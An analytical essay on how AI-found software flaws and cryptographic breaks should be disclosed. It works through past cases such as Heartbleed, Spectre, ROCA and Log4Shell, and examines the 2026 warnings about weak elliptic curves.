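In 2005 Eric Rescorla published *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, a study of how fast people found flaws in several programs. Rescorla saw no clear sign that the programs were running out of flaws. If the supply is effectively endless, fixing one flaw barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. But publishing the flaw helps attackers break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch.

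In 2014, Schneier and the security researcher Dan Geer both considered whether software flaws are scarce or plentiful. Geer pointed out that removing one flaw is a large improvement if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. He wanted the US government to buy up flaws and publish them, which would work only if they were scarce. Schneier thought they were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others, so tools that removed a whole class of easy ones would still help a lot.

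With cheap AI search, defenders no longer have to remove software flaws one at a time. Suppose a program has 6,000 equally hard-to-find flaws and its maintainers fix 5,400. An attacker searching at random then needs about ten times as long to find a remaining flaw. But if AI also makes the attacker's search ten times faster, finding one takes about as long as before. Attackers have started using AI, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

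However, searches aren't random. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so each patch is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. Stenberg already sees duplicate reports from people who run the same tools.

The evidence is mixed on whether undiscovered vulnerabilities are running out. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious, and researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has checked old code. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in version 148. A newer model may find many flaws in a program where an older one found none, and programmers keep adding new code.

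Rescorla's argument is therefore weaker now for programs whose makers can fix hundreds of flaws and update users automatically. It still applies to neglected software, where a published flaw may remain unpatched for years.

### Early access for defenders

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic limited access to Mythos because the model was good at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. In May, Anthropic said it would release models of this class more widely once it had much stronger safeguards.

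A head start helps only if defenders use it to install patches. Mozilla could do this quickly, but a volunteer with a long queue of reports could not, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to find and fix their flaws. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and if he is right, restricting it protects less than Anthropic claims. The Firefox test suggests that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Even so, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, which would end the head start.

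### Thousands of owners

Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Each project can fix its own flaws without waiting for the others, and users are safer as soon as they install a patch. After a mathematical break, users have to wait for a replacement method before such gradual progress can begin.

A few standards bodies and large companies can organise much of the response to a mathematical break, but nobody has that role for thousands of separate software flaws. Some flaws are in shared components, where one fix can reach many systems. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, gives the example of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, and argues for paying the people who maintain such software. Many smaller projects may have nobody available to fix flaws. By November, maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of Anthropic's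 reports, nearly three in ten.

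## Coordinated disclosure of software and hardware flaws

In coordinated disclosure, the people who can repair a flaw learn about it before the public does. The practice developed among human researchers who reported flaws a few at a time, long before AI systems reported thousands. Even then it sometimes went wrong, as four cases between 2014 and 2021 show.

### From private report to installed patch

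The finder sends the software's maker a private report, usually with steps or a short program that triggers the flaw. The maker reproduces the problem, works out which versions have it and judges how serious it is. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many companies, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff try to verify the report and may decline it if it is minor or they are short of time. If they accept it, they contact the maker and start planning publication.

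Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it secret under an embargo while the maker writes and tests a patch. Any other companies that built the faulty component into their products also need time to prepare updates. On the agreed day the maker releases the patch, and users stay exposed until they install it. A public advisory released with the patch lists the affected versions and gives instructions for users.

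Manion (2018) says in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that disclosure between one finder and one vendor is largely a solved problem, but that disclosure among many vendors is not. Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC and was addressing the US Senate about Spectre and Meltdown.

### Deadlines

Without a deadline, a vendor can put off fixing a flaw for years while the finder keeps it secret. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* therefore sets publication for 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard.

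Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If they do, users get 30 days to install it before the team publishes the flaw's details, so a patch on day 85 means publication on day 115. If there is no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway.

In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publishes a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the maker and the product and gives the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. It is meant to warn companies that build on the product that they will soon have a patch to pass on. Google's AI agent Big Sleep joined the trial. Attackers can learn from the notice which product to examine, but this helps them little when the product is as large as an operating system.

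Vendors met the 90-day deadline of Google's Project Zero for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine in 2020. The deadline probably explains only part of this, since a large company is likely to take a report from Google seriously anyway. Volunteer maintainers with a long queue of reports may miss any deadline, and publishing an unpatched flaw then harms users more than it motivates the maintainers.

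### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL that let visitors read parts of a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs who knew about it and when. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, received private notice on 31 March. Google told OpenSSL's developers only on 1 April, and Akamai, which provides a similar service to Cloudflare's, learned on 4 April.

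Meanwhile the security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw on 2 April and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL and Red Hat, a Linux company, had planned to keep the flaw secret until 9 April, according to Seifried (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*. But OpenSSL disclosed the flaw on the 7th. Seifried, who worked at Red Hat, suspected OpenSSL's developers had reasoned that if two groups had found it, attackers might have too.

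Red Hat and Debian, another maker of Linux systems, had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Amazon had none. The Illawarra Mercury reported that security experts accused Google of selfishness and favouritism. Google had good reason to protect its own users at once, but its reason for waiting 11 days to tell the people who could protect everyone else is less clear.

Between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Within 22 hours all but five of the top 100 sites were safe. Yahoo was one of the five. After two days 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, and on 4 June about 3% were.

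The patch stopped further leaks but didn't protect sites whose private keys attackers might already have copied. To address that risk, a site's owner had to create a new key, get a new certificate and have the old one revoked. Among sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. These were the slower sites, and many careful owners had finished before the first scan. But even among all encrypted sites in the top million, only 23% replaced their certificates between 9 and 30 April.

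Site owners did little better at replacing and revoking *extended validation* certificates, for which an authority checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that weeks after the announcement, owners of vulnerable sites had not replaced 67% of these certificates and had not revoked 88%. Anyone who had stolen a site's key could keep impersonating the site until the certificate expired, which in some cases was more than two years away.

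Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, starting with a randomly chosen half. Eight days later, 39.5% of that half had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed. The most common reasons they gave for not patching a machine were that they had missed it or did not control it directly. So a specific warning can help even when the flaw has been in the news for weeks. The experiment left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines, because their owners probably had no way to patch them.

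### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it used can leave traces in a small, fast memory called the cache. A malicious program can work out what the data was by timing how long different items take to load. Meltdown used this technique to read the operating system's memory, and Spectre used it to make other programs leak secret data. Together they affected most computers and phones in use.

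Nobody could repair the chips already sold, but operating systems could work around parts of the problem. Chip makers could also change some of a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions inside it. Many machines needed both operating system changes and microcode updates.

Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM about the Spectre flaws on 1 June 2017. The usual 90-day disclosure period would have ended in August, but Intel (2018) told Congress that Project Zero had extended it to 9 January 2018 because the companies needed time to coordinate. ARM told some customers within ten days, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Intel took longer to notify other companies. Microsoft and Apple learned in August, and Red Hat and SUSE in September, according to a timeline that a Linux maintainer presented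 at the Kernel Recipes conference (2019). Computer makers were first notified on 29 November, six weeks before the planned announcement, according to a confidential Intel document described by SearchSecurity.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, told eWeek that the Linux companies would normally prepare a patch together, but that Intel wouldn't let them talk to each other and never told Oracle about the flaws.

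The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through a large change to how the system handles memory. Willison (2018) calls these patches the biggest public clue and quotes an observer who noticed one looked like a security fix with a deadline. The companies published on 3 January, after 216 days.

CERT/CC and the US government's response team learned about the flaws that day from the public announcement, yet Digital Trends names the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba among those that Intel had told in advance. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It defended its approach by saying that it had told only companies that could help with the repair, that wider notice would not have produced one sooner, and that every extra recipient made a leak more likely. Intel's reasoning is a fair account of what was needed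 to write the patches, but people who run hospitals and power stations also need time to test a patch and plan for side effects.

The updates had serious side effects. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. An update for Windows 7 contained a mistake that let any user take complete control of the computer. Even the updates that worked slowed down busy servers. Manion advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install anything without significant testing, and thought individual users might gain little from the updates.

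Manion still considered the process reasonably successful, because the main rivals had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. The poor communication was avoidable. When Intel dealt with a related flaw, L1TF, in 2018, it told Linux developers somewhat earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other (Gleixner, 2018, *Handling of embargoed security issues*).

### ROCA

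ROCA was a flaw in the way security chips from the German company Infineon created RSA keys. An RSA key is safe only if its two primes are unpredictable. To save time on a small chip, Infineon's software built each prime from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. M is so large that k has only about 53 bits. The choice of a adds about 255 bits, for a total of about 308, whereas a random prime of this size has about a thousand. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a way to replace M with a smaller number, leaving about 20 billion values of a to try. For each value, a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 checks whether it leads to the prime. The search takes at most about 140 processor-years, which the researchers estimated would cost $20,000 to $40,000 on rented computers.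 The formula also leaves a pattern in the public key, so anyone can tell almost instantly which keys are weak.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing it. The affected chips were in laptops, login tokens and identity cards around the world. Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, had issued about 750,000 affected cards, which people used to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online. The researchers did not tell the Estonian authorities until 30 August.

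Estonia told the public about the flaw on 5 September, six weeks before the researchers announced it and almost two months before they published the full method. It did not explain how the attack worked, and it closed the public directory of cardholders' keys to make it harder for attackers to get the numbers they needed to factor. Online voting in the October local elections went ahead.

The chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. Cardholders could therefore renew their certificates over the internet or at an office, without getting a new card. On the night of 3 November, after the method had become public, the government suspended the certificates on every card that still had a weak key. By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed nearly 500,000 cards, about two-thirds of the total. Many of the remaining cards belonged to people who rarely used them online.

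Estonia's response had two advantages over the response to Heartbleed. One authority could disable all the weak certificates, and people who relied on their cards soon noticed if they hadn't renewed their certificates. A website with a stolen key keeps working normally, so its owner may never feel pressure to replace the key.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let a recorded message include an instruction to fetch data from another computer. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login box. When the website recorded the text, Log4j would download a program from the attacker's computer and run it.

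An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in the Log4j library to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports it, on 24 November 2021. (Chinese regulators reportedly penalised Alibaba for being slow to tell them.) The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government investigation, found that Apache considered an embargo impractical because so many people used the library. Its developers discussed the repair in public from 29 November and posted a test version on 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from the test version, but couldn't confirm it. Apache released the official patch on 10 December.

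Attackers and researchers began searching for vulnerable machines within hours. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

Many owners did not know they had Log4j, because programmers had built it into thousands of other packages and companies had bought products containing those packages. Apache had no list of users to warn. Some software comes with a list of its components, which should in principle show owners whether they have Log4j, but none of the organisations the Board asked had found it that way. Owners who found it often had to wait for the product's seller to issue an update. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three further upgrades before the end of December.

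One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, or about 16 years of one person's full-time work. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and was somewhat surprised to find less successful exploitation than many experts had predicted. That finding is weak because many organisations don't record or report exploitation.

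### How many people to tell

| Case | First report to publication | Who knew in advance | Was there a patch? | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 6 days | A few web companies, with late notice to some Linux makers | Yes | Install it, then replace keys and certificates |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 216 days | Makers of chips, operating systems and computers, and cloud companies | Partly | Install several updates and accept slower machines |
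| ROCA | About 8 months | Infineon, other companies and some governments | For some devices | Renew keys or replace the device |
| Log4Shell | 15 days | Apache and Alibaba, and anyone reading the public code | One day later | Find every copy, then upgrade repeatedly |

If each organisation that learns of a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 organisations and 63% with 100. This is the argument for telling few people. Manion accepts that wider notice increases the risk, but in three decades and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had told privately.

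Insiders do not seem to have ended any of these periods of secrecy early by leaking. Heartbleed became public because a second group found it. Spectre and Meltdown became public because outsiders saw the patches, and the same may be true of Log4Shell. Perhaps nobody leaked because the companies told so few people. But keeping the Linux companies apart did not hide the patches, which anyone could read, and it made them harder to write.

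Manion suggests telling the original makers first, then companies that build on their products, and in rare cases the operators of critical services. The more parties there are, the shorter the embargo should be, because some will be ready long before others. A company that insists on releasing its patch immediately may have to be told last.

Once a flaw is public, the number of people told in advance matters less, and the speed of repair depends mostly on how much each owner has to do. Large websites patched Heartbleed within a day because they had staff who knew what to install. Most owners didn't replace their certificates, which took extra steps and had no visible benefit. With Log4j, finding where the software was installed was often harder than upgrading it.

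### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure want finders to publish flaws immediately. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in 2000, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected, telling Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Attackers may already know about a flaw, and users can't switch off the faulty feature or disconnect the machine until they know too. Publication also puts pressure on the maker and avoids the kind of private head start that favoured companies got with Heartbleed. Log4Shell offers some support for this view, because owners could protect many systems by deleting one file or filtering network traffic before a proper upgrade was ready.

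The reply is that most users can't do much without a patch, while attackers can start work at once. Website owners could not turn off the faulty part of OpenSSL in its settings and had to rebuild the library. With Meltdown, ordinary users had no practical defence until the updates arrived.

The timing of the attacks also favours a short embargo. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before its publication, but attempts began within 22 hours of it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found only one sign of Log4Shell activity before the announcement, which looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's example. So most attackers apparently needed the announcement. But earlier attacks by a careful intelligence agency on a few chosen targets could easily have escaped notice.

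Keeping a flaw secret helps much less once attackers are using it, and both CERT/CC and Project Zero shorten their deadlines in such cases. Immediate publication makes most sense when users also have a workaround. Otherwise, a few weeks of secrecy usually seem worth the risk, but many months are harder to justify, especially now that AI agents can find clues in public code.

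## Disclosing a mathematical break that no vendor can patch

The engineer who found the Log4Shell flaw could report it to Apache, which could write a fix. Someone who finds a fast way to compute elliptic-curve private keys has no equivalent organization to tell. Thousands of companies have built elliptic-curve cryptography into their products, but none of them can fix the underlying mathematics, and warning them all would in effect be warning the public.

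An embargo on a mathematical break can't last long enough for everyone to replace the broken method. Replacing a public-key method takes years, compared with the 90 days that Project Zero allows for a patch, and thousands of people would have to keep the secret until the work was finished. The threat of publication is also less useful when there is no single vendor to hurry.

Even a vague warning about a mathematical break can help attackers find it, because only a few public-key methods are in wide use. A specialist who learns which one is weak, at what key sizes and on what kind of computer can rule out most approaches and concentrate on the rest. By comparison, a warning that Windows has a flaw barely helps an attacker, because Windows has tens of millions of lines of code. Attackers can also study official advice about which methods to stop using, much as they study a software patch.

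### Degrees of release

A finder can choose from several options between silence and full publication.

| Release | Example | What defenders can do | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | IBM kept differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, secret from 1974 until outsiders published it around 1990 | Only insiders can protect their systems | Nothing |
| General warning | The NSA's announcement of 2 December 2026 | Hurry, without knowing what to replace first | There is something to find |
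| Naming the affected systems | Estonia's 2017 announcement about its identity cards | Replace those systems first | Where to look |
| Proof that a method exists | Google's 2026 estimate for elliptic curves | Plan for a danger they can verify | The search will succeed |
| Full publication | Yilei Chen's 2024 lattice paper | Check the claim and design around it | Everything |

Someone who keeps a break secret can sometimes still protect users from it. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret, but had designed its DES cipher to resist it. IBM could do this because it knew of the attack before anyone was using the cipher, whereas nobody can quietly replace a method that billions of devices already use.

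In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that a future quantum computer could break the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin in minutes, using fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That was far more than any existing computer had, but about a twentieth of earlier estimates. Google published the size of its quantum circuit but kept secret the circuit itself, which is the list of operations the machine would carry out.

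The researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the circuit existed. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. They wrote an ordinary program to test circuits for adding points on the curve, the step that accounts for most of the work. The program runs a circuit on many inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations. It derives the inputs from a hash of the circuit, so a designer can't easily prepare a circuit that works only on the test inputs. Google ran the program on its secret circuit and published a short proof that anyone can check, showing that the circuit had passed.

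The proof depended on the testing program being correct. Within weeks, Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof that looked valid, for an even better circuit that did not exist. Google fixed the bugs, and its own estimate still stood. The proof also covered only the circuit, while the figure of 500,000 qubits depended on assumptions about future hardware, which Google published.

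A company with a practical attack that runs on an ordinary computer could prove it more simply, by asking outsiders to generate a public key and then publishing the matching private key. This would settle any doubt about whether the attack works, even for a rival government deciding whether to spend a billion dollars looking for it.

In April 2024 Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a paper describing in full a quantum algorithm that would solve some versions of learning with errors in polynomial time. The algorithm did not apply to the standards that NIST was about to issue, but an improved version might have. Specialists around the world began checking it, and within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen confirmed the mistake and said there was no obvious way to repair it. NIST issued the standards that August.

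If Chen had told only a government agency, only a few people would have been looking for the mistake, and the agency might have delayed the standards while they looked. Publication was a low-risk way to get the claim checked because no existing quantum computer could have run the algorithm, even if it had been correct. A practical attack on current keys would need the same checking, but publishing it could do immediate harm.

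### How Anthropic released the lattice papers

Anthropic sought private review of its lattice results before publishing them in full. On 16 November 2026 it shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and it also sent drafts to the US government. On 30 November it published the papers and proofs, and the group released its assessment that the main attack was far too slow to threaten the standards.

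The group also advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Otherwise, some might have reacted to a headline about a weakness in the new standards by staying with RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. The group suggested using the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

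The two weeks of secrecy went less well. According to Knodel, *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic post on X then pointed readers to the group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel observes that the group was set up to give calm advice, but people took its existence as evidence of a catastrophe.

Even the group's membership list hinted at the subject of the papers before they came out. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) infers from the names that the group expected results about public-key cryptography. It also judges lattice methods easier targets than RSA, with elliptic curves somewhere in between.

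The paper's title leaked because of a more technical mistake. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who claimed to have been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could prove the claim later. Zvi recounts that somebody had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning. Anyone can hash millions of guesses and compare each hash with the posted one, and people who have followed a rumour can guess many of the words. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

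Some security experts complained that Anthropic had caused alarm over an attack that needed an impossible computer. The security researcher Matt Blaze, usually a critic of the AI industry, defended the work, arguing that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries and that nobody can declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers (Blaze, 2026). The complaint and Blaze's defense are both reasonable, since the complaint was mainly about how the news came out. The leaks did little damage because the attack was impractical. If it had been practical, rivals could have learned from similar leaks where to start.

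### The withheld weaknesses

The discoveries about cryptography now in use became public piece by piece over four days. Anthropic and OpenAI say they made them separately "in recent months" and promptly told the US government. They are keeping the exact dates secret.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. It urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and did not make clear whether the discoveries went beyond published research. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call the same day.

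On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice papers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

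The *Financial Times* identified the two companies that day, and they confirmed the report in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not programming errors that a vendor could patch. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

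| Claim | Status by 5 December | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs separately found mathematical weaknesses | Confirmed | Both companies |
| The weaknesses concern cryptography in use | Confirmed | The companies and both governments |
| They are separate from the lattice papers | Confirmed | The companies and the NCSC |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are weak | Inferred | NSA advice and Google's plans for Chrome |
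| The attack runs on ordinary computers | Inferred | The urgency of the NSA's advice |
| RSA is sound | Inferred and disputed | The NSA still accepts it as a stopgap |
| Both labs found the same weakness | Unknown | – |
| What an attack would cost | Unknown | – |

### Why experts suspect elliptic curves

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reviewed the technical guidance line by line within hours of the NSA publishing it with its warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. These include P-256, a NIST standard, and Curve25519, a popular alternative. Together they protect most connections that don't yet use post-quantum methods.

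The main clue is a list of methods that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. It includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It also includes a family of signatures mostly used with Curve25519, and pairing-based cryptography, a specialised technique that usually relies on curves of about the same strength. The list omits RSA. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA recommended P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and allowed 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment.

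A mathematical weakness could easily make one key size unsafe and leave a larger one usable. Suppose, for illustration, that a new attack took 2^(n/4) steps on an n-bit curve instead of the usual 2^(n/2). Breaking a 256-bit key would take 2^64 steps, which a well-funded attacker could carry out. A 384-bit key would take 2^96, about four billion times as many.

Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be an urgent threat without great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none. Another sign of urgency is that the NSA accepted a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, although it had previously discouraged hybrids. Organisations can switch to this hybrid quickly because it is already widely available.

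However, the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call any of the methods broken and had not approved any of them for national security systems. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) traces the approved alternatives to a list the agency issued in 2015, which already left out P-256 and required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. An NSA official who wanted everyone to hurry, for whatever reason, might have copied the old rules.

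Google's actions are harder to explain that way. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities that sign with P-256 keys. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also announced a move away from P-256. Authorities can switch to P-384 or RSA. Google prefers keys that meet the NSA's 2015 rules but doesn't require them, so it still accepts 2,048-bit RSA. NIST estimates that P-256 is stronger than that, about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Banning the stronger option with just over three months' notice while still accepting the weaker one makes little sense unless Google has reason to think NIST's estimate for P-256 is wrong.

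Google hasn't given such a reason. According to Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (2026), Google cited only the NSA's call for more urgency. Google may know something the public doesn't, or it may have read the guidance as Valsorda did, in which case the Chrome decision is not independent evidence.

Opinions differ more about RSA. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Constantin's *Prince* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told engineers to assume that RSA is affected too. This may have been a precaution. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend RSA for its own country's secrets, even temporarily, if it knew of a practical attack. Weak elliptic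 curves are therefore the most likely explanation of the public evidence. A further weakness in RSA is possible, but much less evidence supports it.

### How the warnings caused alarm

On 2 December the NSA's website carried two statements that seemed to conflict. In one, the agency called the discoveries part of a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, issued jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile them, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

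Valsorda suggests that the attack may be so expensive that only a few organisations could use it, which would make the threat immediate for some targets but not widespread. Bellovin adds that the NSA protects some secrets for 75 years or more, so a danger that matters to the agency may not matter to someone who shops online. The officials could have explained this briefly without naming an algorithm.

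On Monday, Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told everyone to adopt those standards faster. Anyone who thought the two announcements were about the same discovery could conclude that the government was recommending broken cryptography. The British confirmed a day later that they were separate.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. Elon Musk issued a warning early on Thursday, but by Friday he was saying there was no immediate risk. The financier Martin Shkreli falsely claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers can do anything quantum computers can, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it publicly. By Saturday, when the companies and the government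 released coordinated statements, a US official felt the need to tell people they did not have to hoard food.

This alarm probably came more from the failure of officials and companies to answer basic questions together than from official silence about the details. People wanted to know whether the discovery was the one published on Monday, whether their bank accounts were safe and what they should do. Officials and companies eventually answered all three questions without revealing anything about the method, and they could have done so on Wednesday.

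### Withholding the method, naming the systems

The case for withholding the details of the attack is strong. They would hardly help a website's owner, who needs to know what to stop using and what to use instead, but an attacker could use them at once. Withholding them also protects traffic that has already been recorded, which no later upgrade can protect, until someone else finds the method.

Goldwasser considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a handful of labs.

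If others will make the same discovery, keeping it secret can only delay attacks, and how much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders act. Two companies have already independently found weaknesses within months of each other. Wang hasn't seen the result but guesses that a Chinese model will find it within a year at most.

A better objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check the advice. Operators are moving to P-384 and RSA because the NSA says they are good enough for now. New attacks often improve, and cryptographers can't judge how far this one might go without seeing it. A partial solution is to let independent specialists read the work in confidence and publish a conclusion, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers. Neither company has published a similar assessment of the withheld weaknesses. One would be valuable even if it only listed the key sizes that the specialists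 still trust.

Knodel thinks journalists and commentators should have waited until Anthropic and the review group were ready, and that the panic did more harm to trust in secure communications than the weaknesses might. She was right about the lattice papers. But she wrote that "we are largely fine" on 3 December, before the companies had confirmed the other discoveries, and part of the rumour turned out to be true. Waiting for disclosure is also less useful when nobody has promised to disclose, and people responsible for old elliptic-curve systems had good reason to start work at once.

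Naming the affected systems is the harder decision. Rival governments would learn from official confirmation which problem to attack and that it has a solution. Confirmation could also start a run on cryptocurrencies, whose owners can't move to a new signature method until the whole network adopts one. When only the companies and a few officials knew of the weaknesses, these were good reasons to keep the names secret for some weeks while browser makers and certification authorities prepared.

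The reasons for secrecy were much weaker after 2 December. Anyone capable of rediscovering the attack could read Valsorda's analysis that same evening, and the Chrome announcement pointed to the same curves a day later. Administrators at hospitals, factories and small companies were the least likely to have read either, and they needed a plain instruction. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses a P-256 key. Google started the replacement of all of them by naming one curve and one date, without disclosing anything about how an attack would work.

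## How long it takes to retire broken cryptography

Google gave certification authorities just over three months to stop signing with P-256 keys. The five earlier methods in the table took much longer to disappear. DES was the US government's standard cipher from 1977, and RC4 was a fast cipher adopted by websites, Wi-Fi networks and Windows. For the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, the first practical attack listed is the first public collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

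| Method | First serious warning | First public practical attack | Official withdrawal | Removal by browsers or major vendors | Latest sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 (key too short) | 1997 | 2005 | 2009 (off by default in Windows) | 2025 (Microsoft removed it from the newest Windows) |
| MD5 | 1993 (flaw in its core) | 2004 | 2011, for signatures | 2009 (certification authorities) | 2026 (network logins) |
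| SHA-1 | 2005 (theoretical attack) | 2017 | 2013 for signatures, 2030 for everything | 2017 (browsers) | 2026 (Windows logins) |
| RC4 | 2001 (predictable output) | 2001 on Wi-Fi, 2015 on websites | 2015, for web traffic | 2016 (browsers) | 2026 (Windows logins) |
| 1024-bit RSA | 2003 (design for a $10 million factoring machine) | None | 2013, for signatures | 2014 (Firefox began dropping it) | 2026 (old devices) |

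In years, the intervals are:

| Method | Warning to attack | Warning to official withdrawal | Attack to removal | Warning to removal | Warning to latest sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 20 | 28 | 12 | 32 | 48 |
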